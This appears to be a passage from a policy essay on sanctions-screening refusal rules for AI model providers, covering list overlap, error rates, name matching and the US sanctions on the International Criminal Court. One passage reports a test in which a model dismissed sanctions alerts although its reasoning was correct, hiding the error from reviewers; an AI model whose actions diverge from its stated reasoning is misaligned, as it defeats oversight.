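A provider could go further and merge every list it can find. In *The Global Sanctions Index (GSI)*, a report for the financial data company LSEG, Meadon counted about 82,000 sanctioned people, companies, ships and aircraft worldwide in March 2025, including each party once however many governments had listed it. The UN had listed about 1,000 of them, a record low share of 1.22 per cent. The world total had grown by 17.1 per cent in a year and the UN list by 0.2 per cent, so the gap between a rule that uses only the UN list and one that uses every list was widening quickly.

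The 82,000 figure only approximates the number of parties a model would refuse. It includes people who face only a travel or investment ban, with no asset freeze. It also leaves out companies that OFAC's 50 Percent Rule covers without naming them. That omission may be large, since LSEG (2026) attributes one third of the world's sanctions-linked securities exposure to ownership structures.

A newer count from OpenSanctions is lower, at 74,228 targets from 94 sources on 30 November 2026. The two organisations collect different lists and define a target differently, so the lower count doesn't show that sanctions have shrunk. Even for a single list, the numbers depend on what the compiler counts. OpenSanctions' *UK FCDO Sanctions List* shows 6,450 targets for Britain on 20 November but 7,153 searchable records, which include items such as cryptocurrency wallets. The target count is very close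 to the one on Sanctions Checklist.

### How far the lists overlap

CSIS calculated the share of active American designations that the EU or the UK had also listed. The American programme on Russia covers more than 1,900 individuals and more than 4,300 entities. The EU or the UK had also listed 74 per cent of the individuals and 31 per cent of the entities, or roughly 1,400 people and 1,300 entities. A model that required two listings out of three (US, EU and UK) before refusing would therefore refuse about 2,700 of the 6,200 Russia-related targets that an American home-state rule refuses. About 3,000 of the 3,500 it let through would be entities.

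Partners have matched about 65 per cent of the American listings on Myanmar, so the same quorum would keep most of the refusals based on those listings, but it would remove almost all the Cuban ones.

CSIS warns that the size of a programme drives these shares. Suppose the United States lists 1,000 companies and the EU lists 300, all of them also on the American list. The EU has then matched only 30 per cent of the American names, even if the two have never disagreed about a company that both examined, while the United States has matched 100 per cent of the EU names. In the actual data, the United States has matched between 40 and 80 per cent of active EU and UK designations, so size does not explain the whole gap.

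If that range holds for the whole of the EU and UK lists, each contains between 1,300 and 3,900 names that the SDN List lacks. A merged list of all three would then have about 21,000 to 27,000 names. Switching from the home-state rule to the any-list rule would lengthen an American provider's list by 7 to 39 per cent and more than triple a French provider's.

Overlap also changes over time. CSIS calls listings synchronised if governments make them within 90 days of each other, but most matching listings over the past two decades were further apart. The lag is much shorter for Russia than for Iran. Coordination tends to be high in the year of a crisis and drop by half by the second year.

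Oil tankers are the clearest example of how this affects the rules, because *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, 2025) lists every overlap among the American, EU and British lists. The figures below for "any" and "two of three" are calculated from its counts.

| Rule | Tankers refused, January 2025 | Tankers refused, 31 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three lists | 311 | 575 |
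| Two of three | 77 | 386 |
| All three | 17 | 122 |
| Home state, US | 216 | 216 |
| Home state, EU | 79 | 444 |
| Home state, UK | 110 | 423 |

The United States sanctioned no tankers between the two dates. An American provider using its home list would have had no change in refusals, even though that list went from the longest to the shortest. Under the agreement rule, refusals would have risen sevenfold, mainly because the Europeans were listing ships that the United States had already sanctioned.

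Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* gives a later count of 671 ships on the EU list, 627 on the UK list and 178 on both of those and the American list. From these counts, I calculate that 740 ships are on at least one list. Only 15 are on the American list alone, down from 162 in January 2025. Agreement on tankers therefore mostly came late, while the lists have never agreed on Cuban companies.

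These counts give every listing equal weight, but listings differ in importance. Brooks and Harris found that tankers under American sanctions carried about 80 per cent less in February to July 2025 than in the same months of 2021, a much sharper fall than for ships under European sanctions alone. They suspect that buyers and ports fear American secondary sanctions more, though they caution that the correlation may not be causal and that some of their groups are tiny. If they are right, many traders already avoid the ships that an American provider's model would refuse, so the count overstates how much the model's refusals add.

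### The 50 richest Russians

In *Asymmetric sanctions on Russian individuals*, Djankov checked which of the 50 richest Russians, as ranked by Forbes just before the 2022 invasion, had been sanctioned by the United States and the EU by March 2025. He found eight on the American list only and two on the EU list only. He writes that "half" of the 50 are on the EU list. If that means exactly 25, then 23 people are on both lists, 33 are on at least one and 17 are on neither. These counts fit his remark that about a third of the sanctioned people had escaped one of the two governments, since 10 of 33 is 30 per cent.

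The sample is small enough to count each rule's mistakes individually. Under the legal standard used in the table, a refusal is wrong if the user's own government allows the deal. The table assumes that one user in Lyon and one in Houston each ask for help with a contract with each of the 50 parties, and that only local law applies to each user. All the figures are calculated from Djankov's counts.

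| Rule | People refused | Wrongly refused in Lyon | Wrongly served in Lyon | Wrongly refused in Houston | Wrongly served in Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-list | 33 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement | 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Home-state, American provider | 31 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Home-state, French provider | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| User-jurisdiction | 25 in Lyon, 31 in Houston | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

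The rule in the last row makes no mistakes because it applies local law, and the table counts mistakes by local law. By the moral standard, the result depends mostly on the eight people listed only by the United States. Djankov suspects that their business ties in Europe kept them off the EU list, but VoxEU's *Patterns in sanctions on Russian individuals* reports that Western investments did not significantly affect who was sanctioned. If all ten disputed people deserve to be listed, the agreement rule makes ten mistakes and the any-list rule makes none. If none of them do, the numbers are reversed.

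### Combining lists that make mistakes

Nobody appears to have measured how often governments list people who don't deserve it, so any estimate of how combining lists affects errors has to start from invented rates. Suppose three governments examine the same parties, and each wrongly lists a share $f = 0.02$ of the innocent ones and misses a share $m = 0.3$ of those who deserve to be listed. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that one government's mistake doesn't make another government more likely to make the same mistake.

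The any-list rule wrongly refuses 5.9 per cent of innocent parties ($1 - 0.98^3$), because a mistake by any one of the three governments is enough. It misses 2.7 per cent of deserving targets ($0.3^3$), because a target gets through only if all three governments miss it. The agreement rule wrongly refuses 0.0008 per cent of innocent parties ($0.02^3$), because all three governments have to make the same mistake. But it misses 65.7 per cent of deserving targets ($1 - 0.7^3$), because one government's oversight is enough to let a target through.

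For a quorum of $k$ out of $n$ lists, the general formulas are

$$\text{wrongly refused} = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i} f^{i}(1-f)^{n-i}$$

$$\text{missed} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}(1-m)^{i} m^{n-i}$$

The first adds up the ways in which at least $k$ governments wrongly list an innocent party, and the second adds up the ways in which fewer than $k$ list a party that deserves listing. To convert the percentages to counts, suppose the governments examine 10,000 innocent parties and 1,000 that deserve listing.

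| Rule | Innocent parties refused | Deserving targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| One list alone | 200 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
| Any of three | 588 (5.9%) | 27 (2.7%) |
| Two of three | 12 (0.12%) | 216 (21.6%) |
| All three | 0.08 (0.0008%) | 657 (65.7%) |

On these assumptions, a provider that refused parties on at least two of the three lists would refuse fewer innocent parties and miss fewer that deserve refusal than a provider that relied only on its home government's list.

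The best combined rule depends on how bad a missed target is compared with a wrong refusal. If a missed target is $r$ times as bad, the total harm, measured in wrong refusals, is $588 + 27r$ under the any-list rule and $12 + 216r$ under the two-of-three rule, so the any-list rule is better only if $r$ is above about 3. The agreement rule beats the two-of-three rule only if a wrong refusal is at least 37 times as bad as a miss. A provider might reasonably pick the any-list rule for payments to arms dealers but find it too strict for help with a letter.

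### When the lists share their mistakes

These results depend mostly on the assumption that the lists are independent, which is false. If one government investigates some of the parties and the other two copy its decisions, three lists are no better than one for those parties.

| Rule | Wrongly refused, no copying | Wrongly refused, half copied | Missed, no copying | Missed, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
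| Any of three | 5.9% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 1.1% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 1.0% | 65.7% | 47.9% |

Copying weakens the best feature of each extreme rule. The any-list rule misses about six times as many targets as it does without copying, and the agreement rule loses nearly all of its protection for innocent parties. Even if the governments copy only one decision in ten, the agreement rule wrongly refuses 0.2 per cent of innocent parties, 250 times the rate without copying. If they copied every decision, all three rows would show 2 per cent wrongly refused and 30 per cent missed.

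There are signs of such dependence in the data. OpenSanctions describes virtually all sanctions lists as building on the UN's. LSEG's *Understanding sanctions with the Global Sanctions Index (GSI)* reports that the number of sanctioned parties worldwide rose by only about 1 per cent in March 2022, when many governments were sanctioning Russia. The governments were mostly listing the same small group. They may have copied one another or separately picked the same obvious targets, and the totals are consistent with either.

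Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil outside normal shipping channels, provides a rough test of whether governments miss the same targets. *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026), by the Ukrainian research centre KSE Institute, identified 862 such ships that have carried Russian oil since the start of 2023. In June 2026 the EU had not listed 314 of them, the UK had not listed 312 and the United States had not listed 635.

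1. As shares of the fleet, the omissions are 36.4, 36.2 and 73.7 per cent.
2. If they were independent, the share missing from all three lists would be the product of these, or 9.7 per cent, which is about 84 ships.
3. KSE Institute found 279 ships that none of the three had listed, and neither had Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

Of the 312 ships that Britain had not listed, 279 were on nobody's list. That is more than three times the number expected if governments listed ships independently, even with three extra governments that could have listed them, so adding lists helped much less than the formula suggests.

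Copying is not necessarily the explanation, because some of the 862 ships have stopped operating or left the Russian trade, and every government has the same good reason to ignore those. After removing such ships, KSE Institute counts 194 remaining targets for the EU, 195 for the UK and 496 for the United States. It also finds that a small number of ships carry a large share of the oil, so missing one tanker can matter more than missing twenty others.

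The error model fits other disputes badly. Europe has chosen not to follow American policy on Cuba, so a Cuban hotel company's absence from the EU list isn't a "miss" in any useful sense. A quorum can average out mistakes, but when governments disagree about policy, it amounts to a vote among them.

### Names that match the wrong person

Even a perfect list leads to wrong refusals if the model applies it to the wrong people. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report from TransUnion, a large credit bureau, described him as a possible match for names on the SDN List. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people whose files contained similar alerts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the alerts only for the 1,853 people whose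 reports TransUnion had sent to businesses.

A model that refuses whenever a first and last name match a listed name makes the same comparison as TransUnion's software did. If a listed man is one of 200 people with his name, and each is equally likely to come up in a request, 199 out of 200 refusals will involve the wrong person.

Longer lists produce more of these mistakes. If each listed name has about the same number of namesakes, a provider that screens against all 74,228 OpenSanctions targets will get roughly 74 times as many false matches as one that screens against only the UN's 1,007. The any-list rule therefore wrongly refuses additional people whom the error formulas above don't count, because those people were never on any list.

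### Lists that are out of date

A model learns some listed names from its training data, but the lists change too fast for a provider to rely on that. OpenSanctions' *US Sanctions* showed 35,588 records for the SDN List in January 2026 and 38,569 by 30 November. A model that recalled the January list perfectly would miss at least 2,981 of the November records, or nearly 8 per cent. OpenSanctions' *EU Sanctions* showed 7,524 records in the EU's file in March and 8,348 by 30 November, so a model that had learned the March file perfectly would miss about 10 per cent. The true gaps are larger if governments also removed names, because the net increase would then understate the number of additions.

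It is also generous to assume that a model remembers every listed name. No published test appears to show how many names on the SDN List a model can recall, and companies that appear in few documents are presumably the hardest to remember.

Relying on a model's memory of the lists also causes wrong refusals. If OFAC removed Karsholm Freight from its list in May, a model with training data from January would keep refusing the company's customers until the provider trained a new one. A single outdated list is enough to keep these refusals going under the any-list rule, or to let a newly listed target through under the agreement rule if the outdated list lacks its name.

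Looking names up in a current list avoids most of this, but official files can be late too. The Council of the European Union publishes new listings in the EU's Official Journal, and the European Commission then copies them into the database that most screening software uses. OpenSanctions' *Frequently asked questions* puts this delay at up to 21 days. Avoiding it requires watching for amendments to more than 120 EU regulations. OpenSanctions does this and says it transcribes new names within about three hours.

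A file can also become outdated without warning. OpenSanctions' *UK HMT/OFSI Consolidated List of Targets* notes this dataset would receive no updates after 28 January 2026, when the UK Sanctions List became the only official source. A program that still reads the old copy could run normally for months while missing every new UK listing.

New names are added unevenly, so the average pace is a poor guide to how often a provider should update its copy of the lists. The data company LexisNexis counted 1,397 targets added to the UN, EU, US and UK lists in the first half of 2025, or about 54 a week (Crowdfund Insider, *Sanctions Activity Moderated in 1H2025*). But the United States alone sanctioned 505 companies in February 2024 and 72 in March, according to Bernatskyi (2024) in *Un(packing) Sanctions Data*. A week-old copy may therefore be missing almost no names or several hundred.

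### A test of AI models on sanctions alerts

Even if a provider uses a current list, someone has to decide whether a similar name found by the software belongs to the same person. Huyut (2026) tested whether open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself, could make that decision in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study's data.

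The watch list contained 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists. The SDN List was missing because its download server could not be reached on the day. Huyut then generated 12,200 artificial bank customers:

- 1,200 were listed people, with names in forms such as an alias, a Turkish spelling or a typing error. Half had a date of birth that agreed with the list and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month.
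- 11,000 were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years apart from them, some had the same date of birth and a similar surname, and the rest were a general population.

Ordinary software searched the watch list for similar names and raised 5,823 alerts, but it missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people. It found every exact name and alias but only 69 per cent of Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding a second search based on embeddings (numerical representations of text) raised that figure to 74 per cent.

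Three models then judged each alert under a written policy of 291 words. They received the customer's name, date of birth and nationality along with the full list entry. They could dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the person listed, and otherwise had to pass it to a human investigator. Huyut compared them with a simple program that dismissed alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted.

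| Method | Listed people dismissed | Same, after correcting the data | Innocent customers sent to a human, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every alert to a human | 0% | 0% | 135.5 |
| Date program | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

Gemma passed on only 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert, against 298 for the date program. The models could usually distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one, which the program can't do.

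The result for listed people is less reassuring. All three models passed the planned test, which required each to miss at most 2 percentage points more of them than the date program did. Huyut then found an error in the data. For 21 listed customers, the generator was supposed to change one digit of the birthday but had produced a date that conflicted with the list. The program had dismissed these customers as the policy required, but the analysis had counted this as a mistake. Without these customers, the program missed nobody and none of the models passed. Huyut reported both analyses, though the second was not planned.

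The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, against the policy's instructions. Gemma often mistook a changed word order or a typo for a different name. In 17 of its 24 mistakes, Qwen assessed the name and date correctly but dismissed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut suggests having a program compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but did not test this.

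All three models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better. An AI provider would face a harder task, though, because the models in this test relied heavily on the date of birth, and the manager in Lyon who asks for a contract with "Viktor Karsholm" will seldom give his date of birth. Without it, a model can't tell a listed person from someone with the same name. The model could ask her for it, or for a company registration number, before refusing.

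Matching names matters even more to a provider that counts listings. Huyut linked British and EU entries that shared a name and a date of birth, which reduced the 7,103 entries to 5,296 people. If each link joined one entry from each list, about 1,800 people were on both, or roughly half of each list. Some of the others may be on both under spellings that the software failed to connect. Such counts, including the shares that CSIS measured, may therefore somewhat understate how much the lists overlap.

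Failing to link two entries for the same person is harmless under the any-list rule, because either entry is enough for a refusal. But under a quorum of two, if the UK list has "Viktor Karsholm" and the EU list has "Wiktor Karsholm", and the software treats them as two men with one listing each, the model will help him under either name.

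## When one government forbids a service that another protects

The United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) on its SDN List on 9 October 2026, but the UN, the EU and the UK have not sanctioned it. The court, based in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and similar offences. Its 125 member countries include the whole EU but not the United States. An American provider may therefore soon have to refuse a customer that European governments want it to keep. Better name matching would not help the provider, because it is clear which organisation the listing means.

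### From one prosecutor to the whole court

Executive Order 14203, which President Trump signed on 6 February 2025, declares a national emergency over the International Criminal Court's efforts to investigate or prosecute "protected persons". These are Americans and people from allied countries, such as Israel, that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, at the same time, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*.

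Judges and other officials followed in batches. Each time, OFAC issued a short general licence so that Americans could end their dealings with the people named. *General License No. 1* (2025), for example, gave Americans until 8 July 2025 to end dealings with the first four judges, and required any payment to a judge to go into a blocked account in the United States.

| Date | Who was added | Time to end dealings |
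|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 33 days |
| 20 August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou, two deputy prosecutors | 30 days |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | 30 days |
| 18 August 2026 | Further officials, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane | 30 days |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 180 days |

The stated grounds are mostly the judges' rulings. ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) reports that the United States listed Prost for authorising an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, and Guillou for authorising arrest warrants against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The programme also covers groups outside the court, such as the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, which OFAC's *International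 Criminal Court-related Designations; Counter Narcotics and Counter Terrorism Designation Updates* (2025) added in September 2025.

By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people under the order, according to a State Department fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). According to Social Europe, they included nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges. The fact sheet also announced sanctions on the court itself. Steptoe reports that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and others said they "regret and strongly disagree with" the decision.

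### What the judges lost

Guillou can't use Visa or Mastercard, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. He has lost access to most digital services and can't order anything online if an American intermediary is involved. Prost's banks cancelled her credit cards from the Netherlands and her native Canada, although neither country had sanctioned her. She also began to lose services from Amazon and Google.

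Rubenfeld and Coyle (2026) report in *EU court ruling may limit reach of US sanctions* that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also stopped responding to her. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI model that turns away a sanctioned person. Amazon presumably acted against her account, so it would have made no difference whether she asked about a war crimes case or the weather.

The facts of the best-known case are in dispute. According to DW, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts had been frozen. Khan said the mailbox was his professional Microsoft account, and Microsoft denied the allegation. If Microsoft disconnected him, an American company cut off an official in The Hague while the court itself was not on any sanctions list. If the court closed the account to protect its other Microsoft services, the fear of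 a refusal had much the same effect as an actual one.

The court has since moved to openDesk, an office suite made in Germany. The CCBE, which represents Europe's bar associations, says restrictions on digital tools forced the change (CCBE, 2026). According to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*, the court has also rearranged its finances to avoid the dollar and now uses only a few banks that are willing to make payments without American involvement.

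Prost may at least be able to keep a bank account. On 11 June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Slovenian bank that had refused a customer who was on the American list but on no EU or UN list. Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) explain in *European Court of Justice* that a bank may not refuse a consumer a basic payment account solely because a country outside the EU has sanctioned him, though it may treat the listing as one factor when assessing his money-laundering risk. The ruling depends on a directive that gives everyone lawfully resident in the EU a right to such an account. There is no equivalent right to use an AI model, so the judgment wouldn't oblige a provider to serve Guillou.

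### What the October licences permit

OFAC gave the court more time than it had given the judges, and more exceptions. National Law Review summarises the four general licences that it issued with the listing:

- General Licence 13 covers whatever is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to maintain or wind down the court's operations and contracts. Its examples include salaries, rent, member states' contributions and routine commercial services. It ends just after midnight, Washington time, on 7 April 2027.
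- General Licence 14 covers telecommunications, internet services and business software, with no stated end.
- General Licence 15 covers the court's pension payments.
- General Licence 16 covers the care of nine named detainees, one of whom is the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte.

The US asset freeze began on 9 October, and an American company that deals with the International Criminal Court today needs a licence that covers what it does. European officials have misleadingly described the measures as not yet in force. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, spoke of the six months "before the US measures take effect", according to Yeni Şafak's *EU has options to protect ICC from US punitive measures*.

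None of the four licences covers people or organisations that the United States has sanctioned separately. Requests from the court's catering manager and from Guillou's office can therefore have different answers even before April. The same problem affects the Office of the Prosecutor, since both deputy prosecutors are on the SDN List. If a staff member asked an American model to polish a legal argument for either deputy, General Licence 13 would not cover the work. The provider would need to know whom the work was for, which users seldom say.

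The April date could also change, because the State Department says it can adjust General Licence 13 depending on whether diplomacy with the court's member countries succeeds.

### Whether General Licence 14 covers an AI assistant

If General Licence 13 ends in April, an American provider could keep serving the court only under General Licence 14 or a specific licence of its own. General Licence 14 doesn't plainly cover an AI assistant. Cybernews quotes its central phrase, "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and gives email, web hosting and video conferencing as examples. National Law Review adds cybersecurity, data storage, backup, related cloud services, and enterprise software for tasks such as payroll, procurement and personnel, but neither account mentions AI.

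An assistant built into an office suite has the strongest case for being covered by the licence. If the court may use the suite, it would be odd to require Microsoft or Google to remove the assistant from it. A separate chatbot is less clearly covered. It runs in the cloud, but the licence appears to allow only cloud services that support the listed functions, and drafting a legal filing isn't obviously one of those functions.

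The communications phrase may be broader than it looks. OFAC has used it for other countries, and its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) describes a licence for Iran that treats social media, collaboration platforms, e-learning, online games and automated translation as incident to communication. On that reading, a model that translates a filing from French into English probably qualifies. A model that writes the filing fits less well, because the user is communicating only with the model.

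However, OFAC had to name those services to make the Iranian licence clear. It published the list in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the omission of AI assistants means little. Their omission from an October 2026 licence is harder to dismiss, because OFAC knew by then that offices used them.

Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks General Licence 14 was meant to avoid strengthening Europe's case for its own technology. He suggests that the United States might not turn off "email and Slack" even when it sanctions an organisation in an allied country. If he is right about the purpose, OFAC would have little reason to enforce the licence against a chatbot provider. But a provider that relied on this would be guessing at the government's motives, and would pay the penalty if it was wrong.

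The licence also doesn't authorise exports that other American laws control, and this second limit could matter more for the most capable models. If the Commerce Department again restricted a model's export, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the court would lose access to that model whatever General Licence 14 meant. A careful provider would ask OFAC in writing before April, or apply for a specific licence.

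### How the EU blocking statute works

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American measures against Cuba, Iran and Libya (Al-Haq, *Defending Justice*, 2025). It updated the statute in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran. Despite its name, the statute does not concern asset freezes.

The statute forbids EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage it. Anyone who loses money because of a listed law can claim compensation from whoever caused the loss. Executive Order 14203 is not in the annex, so the statute does not currently stop a European company from dropping the court as a customer.

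The Court of Justice explained how far the ban goes in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, decided in December 2021. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. The United States put the bank back on the SDN List in November 2018, and Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, ended the contracts early without giving a reason. The bank argued that the termination was void because Telekom had acted to obey American sanctions.

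The judges settled three points:

1. The ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything.
2. A company may end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying a law in the annex, the company must prove that it had another reason.
3. A national court can annul the termination, but it must first ask whether the resulting losses to the company would be disproportionate. It should also consider whether the company applied for permission to comply.

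Under the first point, a provider whose AI model refused automatically could not defend itself by saying that Washington had never told it to refuse that customer. The second point would make it risky to explain refusals. Under the home-state rule, a provider can help users by telling them which list led to a refusal. If the statute covered the American measures, that message or a published refusal rule would shift the burden of proof to the provider. The provider would then be safer in court if it kept its refusals vague, though vague refusals are less useful to everyone else.

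The third point favours companies with large American businesses. An American group whose European subsidiary faced heavy US penalties could argue that a duty to serve would be disproportionate. A French provider with few American customers would find this argument harder to make.

Such reasoning has made the statute weak in practice. Social Europe, in an opinion piece that calls on the Commission to use it, concedes that most European firms left Cuba and Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. The piece argues that the court's situation is different because companies supplying it with meals or electricity have little to lose in the United States. That is plausible for a caterer in The Hague, but hardly for an AI provider that has American investors, customers or data centres.

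### Why the Commission has not used it

In January 2025, before the sanctions began, Evenson (2025) asked the Commission on behalf of Human Rights Watch to prepare the statute. Slovenia made the same request that June, after the United States listed a Slovenian judge, according to JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions*. Belgium has also called for blocking measures. In May 2026 the Commission was still promising to "assess concrete measures" (Eunews, 2026).

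The Commission can add the executive order to the annex without prior approval, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of member states objects within two months. An objection is unlikely, according to Social Europe.

Officially, the Commission is waiting because talks might still persuade Washington to lift the sanctions. On the day of the listing, it said the six-month period "still leaves room for dialogue", according to Eunews' *US sanctions against CPI* (2026). Five days later it had made no decision, and EU leaders planned to ask the United States to withdraw the measures, according to UNN's *The EU is in no hurry to protect the International Criminal Court* (2026). Social Europe attributes the delay to the Commission's habit of avoiding confrontation with President Trump. Both explanations could be true, because leaving a threat unused can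 help in negotiations and also avoid a quarrel.

The court has less time than the diplomats suggest. In October its registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, asked the Commission to tell European companies what their obligations were and to consider the statute. He said the uncertainty was already affecting groups that help victims in Ukraine and Uganda. If the two-month objection period runs in full, the Commission would have to act by about 7 February 2027 for the ban to apply when General Licence 13 ends.

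The Commission answered the request for guidance with a notice. According to Anews, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said on 4 December that the Commission had recently published it to reassure EU companies serving the court that they should continue. He would not say whether the statute would follow. The notice may ease suppliers' concerns, but it can't forbid them to stop and gives the court no claim for compensation. An AI provider in Paris can cite it as a reason to keep the court's account open, but it doesn't protect a provider in Dublin that belongs to an American group from US penalties.

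### China's laws against compliance

Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. The law has no annex naming foreign laws, so a provider can't check a list to see which sanctions it must ignore.

The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules, also from 2021, are closer to the European statute. They cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, and a company can apply for an exemption. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that let officials summon companies that carry out the foreign measures and order them to change their conduct.

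The Shanghai Maritime Court's 2026 judgment against the Singapore carrier shows that one private company can win such a claim against another. Mondaq's *Sanctions And Export Control Update* (2026) lists a Chinese ruling of this kind among the year's key developments for Norwegian firms.

These laws can put a French provider in the position that an American one faces in The Hague, although none of them protects the ICC, which isn't Chinese and which China has never joined. On 23 April 2026 the EU froze the assets of seven Chinese entities for supporting Russia's military, according to Steptoe. Two days later China's Commerce Ministry condemned the EU's "long-arm jurisdiction" and demanded that it delist the Chinese companies. China had meanwhile restricted exports to seven European defence companies, but said this was about arms sales to Taiwan.

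Suppose a French provider has an office in Shanghai and one of those seven entities is a customer there. EU law requires the provider to stop serving it. If Beijing regards the freeze as discriminatory, Article 12 forbids the provider to stop for that reason. Both duties apply at once, with no six-month licence to separate them, so the provider would breach one of them whichever refusal rule it used. It would have to close the office, seek an exemption or accept the risk.

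### One filing under every rule

Marieke Visser, a fictional Dutch employee of the ICC's registry (its administrative office), asks a model to help her draft a filing. Neither she nor anyone she is drafting it for is on any list. She uses a subscription that the court bought before 9 October 2026, so the court receives the service and is the party to check. The court is on one of the four lists, so $c(p) = 1$.

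The any-list rule makes every provider refuse her. The agreement rule, a quorum of two and the user-jurisdiction rule all make the model help, since the EU hasn't listed the court. Under the home-state rule, an American model refuses and a French one helps. These answers will be the same in May 2027 as today because the rules depend only on the lists, though the law may change in between.

The table below assumes that General Licence 13 ends on 7 April 2027 without a replacement and that General Licence 14 doesn't cover the assistant. It also assumes that the EU hasn't extended its blocking statute and that the French provider involves no Americans in the service.

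| Rule | American provider, before 7 April | American provider, after 7 April | French provider, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-list | Refuses more than the law requires | Refuses as US law requires | Refuses more than the law requires |
| Agreement | Helps lawfully | Helps and breaks US law | Helps lawfully |
| Quorum, $k = 2$ | Helps lawfully | Helps and breaks US law | Helps lawfully |
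| User-jurisdiction | Helps lawfully | Helps and breaks US law | Helps lawfully |
| Home-state | Refuses more than the law requires | Refuses as US law requires | Helps lawfully |

Five rules, two providers and two periods make 20 combinations. In three, helping Visser through an American provider after April breaks a law. In four, the model refuses her when no law requires it. The other 13 have neither problem.

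An exception for general licences would remove three of the four needless refusals. Both providers could then help her until April under the any-list rule, and the American provider could also do so under the home-state rule. The exception would need an expiry date, because if an engineer forgot to remove it, the model would start to break US law once the licence ended.

If General Licence 14 does cover AI assistants, none of the combinations breaks a law. An American provider that refused Visser in May would be doing so by choice, and could hardly tell her that the government required it. Because this depends on one phrase, the provider ought to settle the phrase's meaning before choosing a refusal rule for the court.

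The French provider faces more legal risk than the table shows. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews, so a French company may well run its model on American servers. A foreign company can be liable if it causes an American one to violate the sanctions. General Licence 14 would probably cover the hosting, as it includes cloud services, but it would not protect an American bank that processed the court's payments after April. The United States can also sanction foreigners who give "technological support" to a listed party, and an AI subscription fits that description fairly well. The provider breaks no French or EU law by helping Visser, but it may still decide that the court's business isn't worth the risk.

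If the Commission adds the executive order to the annex, the legal position depends on which company signed the contract. The blocking statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American ones, but not an American parent that contracts directly. The possibilities below are for the period after April, when General Licence 13 is no longer in force, and still assume that General Licence 14 does not apply.

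| Who has the contract with the court | The model helps | The model refuses because of the US listing |
|---|---|---|
| An American company | Breaks US law | Probably outside the statute |
| Its Irish subsidiary | Very probably causes the parent to break US law | Breaks EU law, unless the Commission has given permission |
| A French company | Lawful in the EU, with some risk of US sanctions | Breaks EU law, unless the Commission has given permission |

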